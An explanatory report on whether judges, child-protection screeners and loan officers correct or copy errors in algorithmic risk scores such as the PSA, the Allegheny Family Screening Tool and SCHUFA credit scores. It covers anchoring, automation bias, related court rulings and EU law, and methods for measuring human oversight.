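# Judges and Caseworkers Anchoring on Algorithmic Risk Scores

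## Risk scores in bail, child-protection and lending decisions

Judges, child-protection workers and loan officers often see a risk score before they make a decision about someone. A risk score is a number or band that an algorithm computes from recorded facts to estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a child's removal from home or an unpaid loan. Some agencies also attach a recommended action to the score, such as release or investigate. The law usually leaves the final decision to a human, partly in the hope that the human will notice when the algorithm is wrong. This section examines whether people do catch the algorithm's mistakes or mostly reproduce them.

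Most of the algorithms are simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, found that most tools in use rely on classical statistics and few use machine learning. Many amount to a table of points. Settings differ more in how much decision-makers can see of how a score was produced, and in how hard it is to depart from it.

### Bail: the Public Safety Assessment

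After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. Dozens of jurisdictions give the judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine inputs: the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

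The PSA produces three results from these inputs. It uses four of them to score the risk of failure to appear in court and seven to score the risk of a new arrest, both from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest, based on whether the current offense was violent, the defendant's youth and parts of the record.

Under the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a forty-year-old with no pending charge gets one point for a misdemeanor conviction, one for a nonviolent felony conviction, one for a missed court date last year and two for a past jail sentence. The total is 5, and totals of 5 or 6 convert to a new-arrest score of 4. If a clerk had added someone else's jail sentence to the file by mistake, the correct total would be 3 and the correct score would also be 3. A judge who could see the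 inputs and spotted the error could correct it in a minute.

Judges who use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can generally see the inputs behind its scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires jurisdictions to print the results for all nine factors and report the three scores separately. It also forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the printout that judges in Utah received during a randomized trial, which also listed the past events behind each input value.

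That printout also carried a recommendation based on the PSA scores and local policy. PSA scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework for turning scores into advice on release, bail and supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells local policy teams to align that framework with their statutes, policies and available resources. The same defendant with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in two counties. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation may be objecting to the prediction or to the county's policy, and the court record will rarely show which.

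In its leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the Arnold Foundation promises that a judge will always make the final decision. A judge overrides the framework's recommendation by setting cash bail where it recommended release without bail, or by releasing the defendant where it recommended bail.

How much a judge knows beyond the score depends on local procedure. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made the first release decision from a file, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or a lawyer. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of an online criminal records search. The trial was designed to add the PSA in half of the cases. A judge in a courtroom with a defense lawyer present has more information to weigh against a score.

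### Child protection: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) for staff deciding whether to investigate, or "screen in", calls to its child-protection hotline. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes where staff have discretion. State law requires an investigation within 24 hours when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, as 17 percent of reports did in 2015. A screener and a supervisor decide together on the rest. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they screened out 52 percent of those calls.

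The AFST draws on far more data than the PSA. The county links its child-welfare files to records from jails, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioral health services, and the software generates more than 800 variables about everyone named in the call. In the first version, the models used 112 of them. One regression model estimated the chance that the county would place the child outside the home within two years, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. The software then scored each child from 1 to 20 on each model. Each step covered 5 percent of the risk distribution, so a placement score of 20 put a child in the top 5 percent.

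The screener saw only one number for the whole call, the highest score of any child on either model, and did not see the inputs or their weights. Under the county's procedure, the screener ran the tool only after speaking to the caller, looking up the family's history and recording a personal rating of risk and safety.

A separate rule governed the highest placement scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that when any child's placement score reached 18, the screen showed a mandatory screen-in alert, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the call. The displayed score was the maximum across both models, so a family could have a 20 from the further-call model without triggering an alert. Supervisors could override the requirement at their discretion, and the county logged and reviewed each override. Staff had no comparable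 rule for closing calls with low scores.

The county gave staff somewhat mixed messages. Trainers told screeners in a three-hour course that the tool did not dictate the response to any call, but the word on the screen was "mandatory." They also explained that the score reflected the family's history, not the present allegation. A screener who had just heard a teacher describe a child's bruises therefore had information that the score left out. In December 2018, the county narrowed that gap by switching to a second version whose inputs include the type of allegation in the current call. The second version also changed the protocols. A high-risk flag now required a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger, and a new low-risk flag covered calls with a score of 10 or under in which every child was older than 12.

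When the developers ran the first model on past calls, its scores often conflicted with screeners' decisions. Screeners had closed 25 percent of the calls that the model would have placed in the mandatory group and investigated 24 percent of those in the lowest-risk group. These figures do not show whether the screeners or the model was right.

### Lending: the credit score

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. Usually one company calculates the score and the lender decides whether to make the loan, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts each consumer's behavior from the past behavior of people with similar characteristics and sells the resulting probability to banks. The woman in the case was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she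 asked for her data and demanded the deletion of entries she considered false, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the decisions.

Some banks let a loan officer approve an applicant who falls below the score cutoff, or refuse one who clears it. The officer may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, or that last year's missed payments followed a hospital stay. But the officer usually cannot inspect the score as a judge can inspect a PSA printout. The CJEU noted that the lender generally does not hold the details behind the score, so the officer may have no way to find a wrong entry in it.

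### Why a decision moves toward a score

Suppose a judge reads a file and estimates a 20 percent chance that the defendant will be arrested again. The judge then sees the defendant's risk score, and 40 percent of past defendants with that score were arrested again. The judge raises the estimate to 30 percent and sets bail. There are at least three possible explanations for the change.

Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen first to pull a later estimate toward it by more than the number's information justifies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. The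 wheel carried no information about the answer, so any movement toward its number was an error.

A risk score does carry information, and that allows for a more flattering account of the same judge. Someone who learns that 40 percent of similar defendants were arrested again ought to reconsider an estimate of 20. The movement can be written as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × score

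Here *w* is the weight the judge gives the score, and a judge who goes from 20 to 30 percent has given it a weight of one half. The right weight depends on what the judge had already considered. A score computed from the criminal record adds nothing if the judge had already weighed that record perfectly, so *w* should be zero. But if the judge had skimmed the record or misjudged its importance, a weight of one half might be too low. Anchoring is the amount by which *w* exceeds the justified weight.

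The judge may also simply have complied with a rule. In that case, the judge's private estimate stays at 20 percent, but the judge sets bail because the framework recommends it, because a departure requires a written explanation, or because nobody will blame a judge who followed the recommendation.

Court and agency files record decisions, but they seldom record what a judge believed before and after seeing the score, and they never record how much weight the score deserved. If judges who see high scores set bail more often, that finding fits anchoring, learning and compliance equally well. Distinguishing among them requires more evidence, such as risk estimates made before and after seeing the score, scores that a researcher or a software fault has made wrong, or a threshold where the rule changes abruptly but the underlying risk does not. The AFST has such a threshold at a placement score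 of 18. A jump in investigations at that score would suggest compliance, since a family that scores 18 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 17.

The remedy depends on why staff follow the score. An agency worried about anchoring might ask staff to commit to a view before they see the score, as Allegheny County's procedure did. That would do little about compliance, which depends on who must approve an override and who is held responsible for a bad outcome. If staff follow a score because it is usually right, they will also accept some of its errors unless they have other evidence.

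Researchers use the term "private information" for what a human decision-maker knows about a case and the algorithm does not. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the algorithm predicts from recorded facts, *X*. The judge predicts from *X* and from unrecorded facts, *U*, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, but the prediction is also affected by noise, *ε*, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner in court. The case for human discretion rests on *U*, but *U* and *ε* influence the judge at the same time, and the judge may feel equally sure of both.

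People sometimes follow a machine even when they have evidence against its output, a tendency called automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false alarm, as when a screener opens an investigation because of a high score although the caller's account points to a misunderstanding. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag, as when a screener closes a call about a hungry, unsupervised toddler because the score is only 3. Psychologists have also documented an opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err stop using it even where it outperforms them.

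Counting overrides is not enough to tell whether discretion works, because the count includes both corrective overrides, made when the score or recommendation was wrong, and departures from sound advice. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court (the selective labels problem). Some overrides do not dispute the prediction. A screener may accept that a family is high-risk and still close the call because a colleague investigated the household last week, and a sentencing judge has to consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk.

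### What courts and legislators assume about human control

Legal safeguards for risk scores rely heavily on the person making the decision. In the leading American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 by a method its owner keeps secret. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

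The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Each report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the score describes groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual. The justices cited the state corrections department's prediction that staff would disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and said they expected judges to use the same discretion to override it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

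It is hard to tell from a transcript how much a risk score influenced a sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But the judge had seen the score and could not know what he would have decided without it, so his statement is weak evidence on anchoring even if it was sincere. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected that a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely whatever the warnings said.

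Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court looked at what the banks did with the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing the score is then unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or covered by the person's explicit consent. A company's legal duties can therefore depend on how closely the people using its scores follow them.

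*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, awareness would not help an officer much if they had four minutes per file and needed a manager's signature to disagree with the system.

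Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it until December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems for credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged scoring model indefinitely without complying with the oversight rule.

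European regulators have become more skeptical of common assumptions about human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists assumptions it considers wrong in its *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025). They include the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgment and that human operators have the authority to decide.

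## How to measure whether people correct or copy an algorithm's errors

A judge can make fewer mistakes after seeing a risk score and still get worse at catching the algorithm's mistakes, so counting the judge's mistakes is not enough. Researchers can also measure the correction rate and error overlap. The correction rate is the share of cases with a wrong algorithmic recommendation that the human decides correctly. Error overlap is how much more often the human and the algorithm are wrong on the same cases than would be expected by chance, given their separate error rates.

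### A worked example

Suppose a county knew the right decision for each of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm's recommendation is wrong in 200 cases. A judge who doesn't see the score is also wrong in 200 cases, including 60 that the algorithm got wrong. With the score, the same judge is wrong in 190 of the same cases, including 120 that the algorithm got wrong.

| | Judge alone | Judge shown the score |
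|---|---|---|
| Algorithm wrong, judge right | 140 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Algorithm right, judge wrong | 140 | 70 |
| Both right | 660 | 730 |
| Judge's total errors | 200 | 190 |
| Correction rate | 70% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The judge makes ten fewer mistakes with the score but corrects far fewer of the algorithm's errors. Working alone, the judge decides correctly in 140 of the 200 cases the algorithm got wrong, a correction rate of 70 percent. With the score, the judge corrects only 80, or 40 percent. The improvement comes entirely from the 800 cases the algorithm got right, where the judge's errors fall from 140 to 70.

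A county that looked only at the totals might keep the tool, and that could be sensible. But the county would be wrong to assume that the judge was still catching most of the algorithm's mistakes. If the judge had kept all 140 corrections and followed the algorithm everywhere else, only 60 errors would have remained.

A judge who did the opposite of every recommendation would have a correction rate of 100 percent, because they would correct all 200 of the algorithm's errors, but they would get the other 800 cases wrong. Researchers therefore also need to measure how often the judge departs from sound advice. In the example, the judge's rate of departure from sound advice falls from 17.5 percent to just under 9 percent.

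Some shared errors occur by chance, so a measure of error overlap has to account for them. If the judge and the algorithm each err in 20 percent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 4 percent, or 40 of the 1,000 cases. Working alone, the judge shares 60 errors with the algorithm, 20 more than expected by chance. With the score, the judge shares 120, which is 82 more than the 38 expected by chance.

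Cohen's kappa puts this comparison on a standard scale. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to test whether people and image-recognition software fail on the same pictures. They counted how often the two were both right or both wrong, then compared that agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

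Kappa is 0 when the judge's errors and the algorithm's errors are unrelated, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same cases. Without the score, the judge and the algorithm are both right in 660 of 1,000 cases and both wrong in 60, so observed agreement is 0.72. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. With the score, observed agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.686 and kappa is 0.52.

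Raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on computer vision, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time. They would agree on 90.5 percent of cases even if neither influenced the other.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa cannot be high when one decision-maker is much more accurate than the other, so a low kappa does not rule out copying. Kappa estimates are also noisy; in the paper's simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. A study of that size could detect a rise in kappa from 0.13 to 0.52, but would probably miss a rise from 0.13 to 0.20.

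### Errors that overlap before anyone sees a score

Klein and colleagues also show that when two decision-makers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the rate at which one copies the other. A kappa of 0.13 would result if the judge copied the algorithm in about one case in eight and decided independently in the rest. But the judge in the example could not have copied the algorithm, having not yet seen the score.

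The judge's and the algorithm's errors overlap because both are based on the same criminal record. Suppose a defendant missed two court dates because the notices went to an old address. The missed dates raise the risk score and make the defendant look unreliable to a judge who does not know about the address.

Judges may rely on such facts fairly mechanically. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of questions about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier bail revocations. They first set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain, which made up 2 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the magistrate. The trees then matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for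 17 of the 21 magistrates.

That match is only slightly better overall than a rule that always refused would achieve, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no cash, in 82.5 percent of all cases. The study also predicts what magistrates decided without measuring whether those decisions were right. It supports the idea that judges and risk tools draw on similar facts, but it does not show that they make the same mistakes.

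When the researchers checked a sample of the unexplained decisions by hand, they traced every one to a data error, to charges outside the county or to details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. A judge's private information would most likely matter in cases like these. Different magistrates gave similar cases the same ruling only about 55 percent of the time. The overlap that exists before anyone sees a score probably differs between judges too, so researchers need to measure it for the judges they are studying.

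A high overlap between a judge's errors and the score's errors is therefore weak evidence of copying. If the overlap rises when judges are shown the score, that is better evidence that the score caused the rise. It still does not prove anchoring, because a judge who gives the score only the weight it deserves will also pick up some of its errors.

### The selective labels problem

Real courts do not know the right decision in every case. When a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant commits pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime while awaiting trial. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. The decisions researchers want to evaluate therefore also determine which outcomes they can see. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective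 Labels Problem*.

Lenders have the same problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. The company could check whether borrowers repaid when an officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but it had no repayment record when an officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, because that loan was never made.

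Cash bail complicates measurement slightly. Some defendants pay it and go home, but their behavior does not show what they would have done without money at stake.

The missing outcomes make it impossible to calculate a correction rate directly. The algorithm can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a restriction on someone who would have done no harm, such as bail for a defendant who would have come back to court anyway. A false negative is the release of someone who then does harm. Researchers can see only half of what judges do with each:

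| Algorithm's error | Judge releases | Judge sets bail |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Corrected, visible | Copied, hidden |
| False negative | Copied, visible | Corrected, hidden |

A researcher who counted only the visible cases would see judges correct every false positive and copy every false negative.

One possible fix is to match each detained defendant with released defendants of the same age who have similar charges and records, and to assume that they would have behaved alike. That assumption may be wrong if the judge detained the defendant because of something outside the record, such as a threat against a witness. When the decision-maker knows more than the data contain, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) yields only a range of possible answers, and needs further assumptions to give a single figure.

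The range of possible results can be too wide to be useful. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated what share of 62 bail judges did worse than an algorithm. They first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

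Researchers have found better ways around the problem. One is to show judges the score in only some cases, chosen at random. Another is to compare judges who handle similar defendants but release different shares of them. A third, covered in a later section, is to use scores that a software fault made wrong.

### Showing the score at random

At first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and worked out what can be learned from such a trial despite the missing outcomes.

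Researchers can easily count false negatives, which are people the judge released and the police then rearrested. They can't count false positives, whether or not the judge sees the score, but the paper's first theorem shows that they can still calculate how much the score changes that number.

Call a defendant harmless if release without bail would not lead to a new arrest. The judge either releases a harmless defendant, which is a true negative, or sets bail, which is a false positive. So in each half of the trial:

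harmless share = true negatives + false positives

Nobody knows the harmless share. But since chance alone determined which cases came with a score, the share should be the same in both halves, apart from sampling noise. The two sums are therefore equal:

true negatives with score + false positives with score = true negatives without score + false positives without score

Moving the terms around gives:

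false positives with score − false positives without score = true negatives without score − true negatives with score

The right-hand side contains only people whom the judge released and who did no harm, and researchers can count them.

Suppose that in the invented county 700 of every 1,000 defendants are harmless, although the researchers don't know this, and that the trial has 1,000 defendants in each half. Without the score, the judge releases 660 people, of whom 80 do harm and 580 do not. With the score, the judge releases 690, of whom 90 do harm and 600 do not. The judge released 20 more harmless people with the score, so there were 20 fewer false positives. There were also ten more false negatives, which leaves ten fewer errors overall. The researchers can work out this difference without learning the totals, which were 200 errors without the score and 190 with it.

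Whether ten fewer errors is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one false positive does ℓ times as much damage as one false negative, then:

change in damage = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives

In the example this equals 10 − 20ℓ, so the score helps if a false positive is more than half as bad as a false negative. For a county that would accept three needless bail orders to prevent one new arrest, the score did harm. D'Amour points out that the calculation needs only two familiar figures, the release rate and the share of all defendants who are released and then do harm.

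The same subtraction can show whether judges correct fewer of the algorithm's errors. The software can calculate a recommendation for every case, even if the judge never sees it, so researchers can sort both halves of the trial by recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this to check whether judges were overriding the PSA correctly.

Suppose that in the invented county, among defendants for whom the algorithm recommends bail, the judge releases 80 who turn out to be harmless when deciding without the score, but only 50 when deciding with it. The judge therefore corrects 30 fewer false positives with the score. Among defendants for whom the algorithm recommends release, the number whom the judge releases and who then do harm rises from 20 without the score to 50 with it. These are false negatives that the judge copied. The algorithm makes the same number of false negatives in both halves,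 so the judge also corrects 30 fewer of them with the score.

In total, the judge corrects 60 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The judge agrees with the algorithm in 130 more cases than before, and 60 of those new agreements are shared mistakes. Researchers could tell from the trial that the correction rate had fallen, but not that it had fallen from 70 to 40 percent, because they wouldn't know that the algorithm made 200 errors. They also couldn't calculate kappa, because chance agreement depends on the error rates.

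A trial of this kind provides less information about how the algorithm would perform without a judge. Cases where the two agree don't affect the comparison. When the judge releases someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. But when the judge sets bail and the algorithm recommended release, the trial doesn't show whether the defendant would have been arrested again without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted 89 such cases among the 943 Dane County cases without a displayed score. The judge could have been right in all 89, in none, or in any number between. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, these cases alone mean that the difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error rates could fall anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Combining data from both halves of the trial can narrow that range.

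The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant "you scored a 6" and the defendant behaves differently because of it, the comparison is invalid. The method also assumes that scores in some cases do not affect decisions in others. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may start to apply its criteria in the other half, and the trial would then probably underestimate the PSA's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to reduce this risk.

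The researchers also define a correct decision narrowly, considering only what a defendant would do if released without bail. Some people would miss court with or without bail, so setting it achieves nothing, but it still counts as the correct decision for them. A trial can show that decisions changed, but not whether judges were anchoring, learning or complying. In Dane County, the researchers found no significant change in the judges' overall error rate.

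### Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

Many courts show judges the score in every case, so there are no cases without it to use for comparison. Angelova and colleagues developed a method for such courts that measures whether judges who override the algorithm predict misconduct better than the algorithm does. They applied the method to 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

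Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases almost everyone will usually release more risky people than a strict colleague, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

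Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. If the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have had a rate of 12 percent, the judge's choices raised the rate by three percentage points. The difference would be zero for a judge who is more lenient than the recommendations but still releases defendants in order of their scores, lowest first.

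Court records contain the judge's own rate but not the algorithm's, because the judge will have detained some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants. The researchers filled this gap using the court's system for assigning cases. A defendant's judge depends largely on the shift, and assignment within a shift is close to random, so on average every judge sees the same mix of defendants below any given score.

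If one judge released everyone below that score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate for the whole group, and it would also apply to every other judge's defendants. Usually no judge releases everyone, but many come close. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 11 percent for judges who release 80 percent of the group, and 12 percent for judges who release 90 percent. A straight line through those points reaches 13 percent at full release, which becomes the estimate for the algorithm. The researchers repeated this at different score cutoffs to cover the range of judges' release rates.

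Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier used differences in leniency in a simpler way. Their method, contraction, starts with the people released by the most lenient judges and counts those the algorithm rates riskiest as detained, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of everyone who remains are known because they were all actually released. But the method cannot evaluate the algorithm on people whom even the lenient judges detained.

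The line Angelova and colleagues drew is the part of their method most open to question. It put the misconduct rate at 14.7 percent if all defendants were released, with a standard error of one percentage point. A more flexible curve gave 13.5 percent. Yet the actual rate was 15.9 percent among the 83 percent of defendants who were released. Taken at face value, the 14.7 percent estimate implies that the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9 percent, so judges were detaining people who were safer, on average, than the ones they released.

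That could be true, but the implied rate is very uncertain. Because the detained group is small, an error of one point in the 14.7 percent would shift the implied rate by about six points. The main finding, that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, held up when the researchers tested it in several ways. In one test, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for everyone else.

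The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. By law, judges in this city are supposed to consider nothing else, but a judge might still release a single parent whose child would otherwise go into care. If the parent later missed a hearing, the method would count the release as poor prediction. Judges might also care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The researchers found similar results when they analyzed each type of misconduct separately and when they weighted offenses by their cost to society, which makes it less likely that this preference explains the findings.

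Because every judge had seen the score, the method cannot show how the score changed anyone's decisions. It also measures only the net effect of each judge's choices, so a judge who corrects 30 of the algorithm's errors and makes 30 new ones can end up with the same result as one who never overrides it.

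## Experiments on how a displayed score changes a person's estimate

Court records seldom show what a judge believed before seeing a risk score, but in an experiment a researcher can ask participants for an estimate before showing them the score. The researcher can also choose which score each participant sees and use old cases whose outcomes are known. However, most participants in these experiments were members of the public working online, and their answers did not affect any defendant. The next section covers trials in working courts, where judges make real decisions but researchers have less control.

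### Telling anchoring apart from learning

A researcher who records a person's estimate before and after the score appears can calculate the weight *w* that the person gave the score:

*w* = (new estimate − own estimate) / (score − own estimate)

For the judge described earlier, who moved from 20 to 30 percent after seeing a score of 40, this gives one half.

Researchers can also measure the weight by asking each person for only one estimate. Suppose one group sees a score of 40 percent and gives an average estimate of 30 percent, while another group reads the same case with a score of 60 percent and gives an average estimate of 40 percent. The scores differ by 20 points and the average estimates by 10, so the weight is again one half. Because both groups read the same case and were assigned scores at random, only the score can explain the difference.

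To identify anchoring, researchers also need a standard of comparison, because neither measurement shows whether a weight of one half is too much. They can compare people's estimates with known outcomes. If giving the score less weight would have made the estimates more accurate, people gave it too much. Researchers can also show people deliberately wrong scores, because a careful reader should give less weight to a score that conflicts with the case file.

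A researcher can also vary only when people see the score. Two groups receive the same file and score, but one must commit to an initial estimate before seeing the score. If the group that saw the score immediately gives final estimates closer to it, the difference comes from the order alone, which is anchoring in the strict sense.

### How far people move

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured the weight with 554 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had done so. They built their own risk tool, which used five facts from the record and was about as accurate as the PSA. A randomly chosen group saw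 the tool's score beside each profile, and the rest saw only the profile. The average weight was 0.61, based on a comparison of the two groups' estimates for the same defendants.

That sounds like a lot, but judged by accuracy it was too little. The researchers paid participants by a formula that rewards honest estimates:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant committed misconduct and 0 if not, so someone who predicts a 30 percent risk for a defendant who then commits no misconduct earns 0.91. Participants who didn't see the risk score averaged 0.756, and those who saw it averaged 0.786. They would have averaged 0.807 if they had copied the risk score.

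Apart from race and gender, participants knew nothing about a defendant that the tool lacked, so they had almost no extra information that could help them improve on its score. The score would not have this advantage in every courtroom.

People seemed much more stubborn in other experiments. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered yes or no, saw a computer program's prediction with a reminder that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants, and then answered again. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6 percent.

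Participants had already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases, though, so it is fairer to look at the 1,458 disagreements. Seeing the prediction reduced these by 290, or about a fifth. Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent.

Relative to the number of initial disagreements, advice had more effect when it predicted a new crime. Disagreements fell by 26 percent in those cases, from 309 to 229, compared with 18 percent, from 1,149 to 939, when the program predicted no new crime. The researchers concluded that advice predicting no new crime had more effect. Twice as many answers did move in that direction, but participants started out more pessimistic than the program, so they disagreed with those predictions far more often.

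A shift in a percentage estimate is hard to compare with a change in a yes-or-no prediction. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 Mechanical Turk workers for both kinds of answer. About half of them answered before seeing the score and could then revise. On average, this group moved their percentages 37 percent of the way to the score, but they changed only 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions. About a third of those changes went against the prediction that the score implied.

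Someone who raises their estimate from 25 to 35 percent may still make the same prediction about whether the defendant will be arrested again. People also did not apply a fixed cutoff, since they predicted a new arrest in 26 percent of the cases where they had put the chance below 50 percent. A judge choosing between release and bail also has to turn a risk into a decision, so the weight people give a score when estimating percentages probably overstates how often the score would change that decision.

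### Race and the weight people give a score

In Green and Chen's experiment with 554 people, the weight participants gave the score varied with the defendant's race, which the overall average does not show. When the score was lower than their unaided estimates, they gave it a weight of about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, they gave it a weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Following a score more in some cases, or for some groups, than in others is called selective adherence.

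A higher score raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small gap that could have arisen by chance (p = 0.076). Analyzing every answer separately gave stronger evidence of a gap (p = 0.003), but answers from the same person or about the same defendant are not independent.

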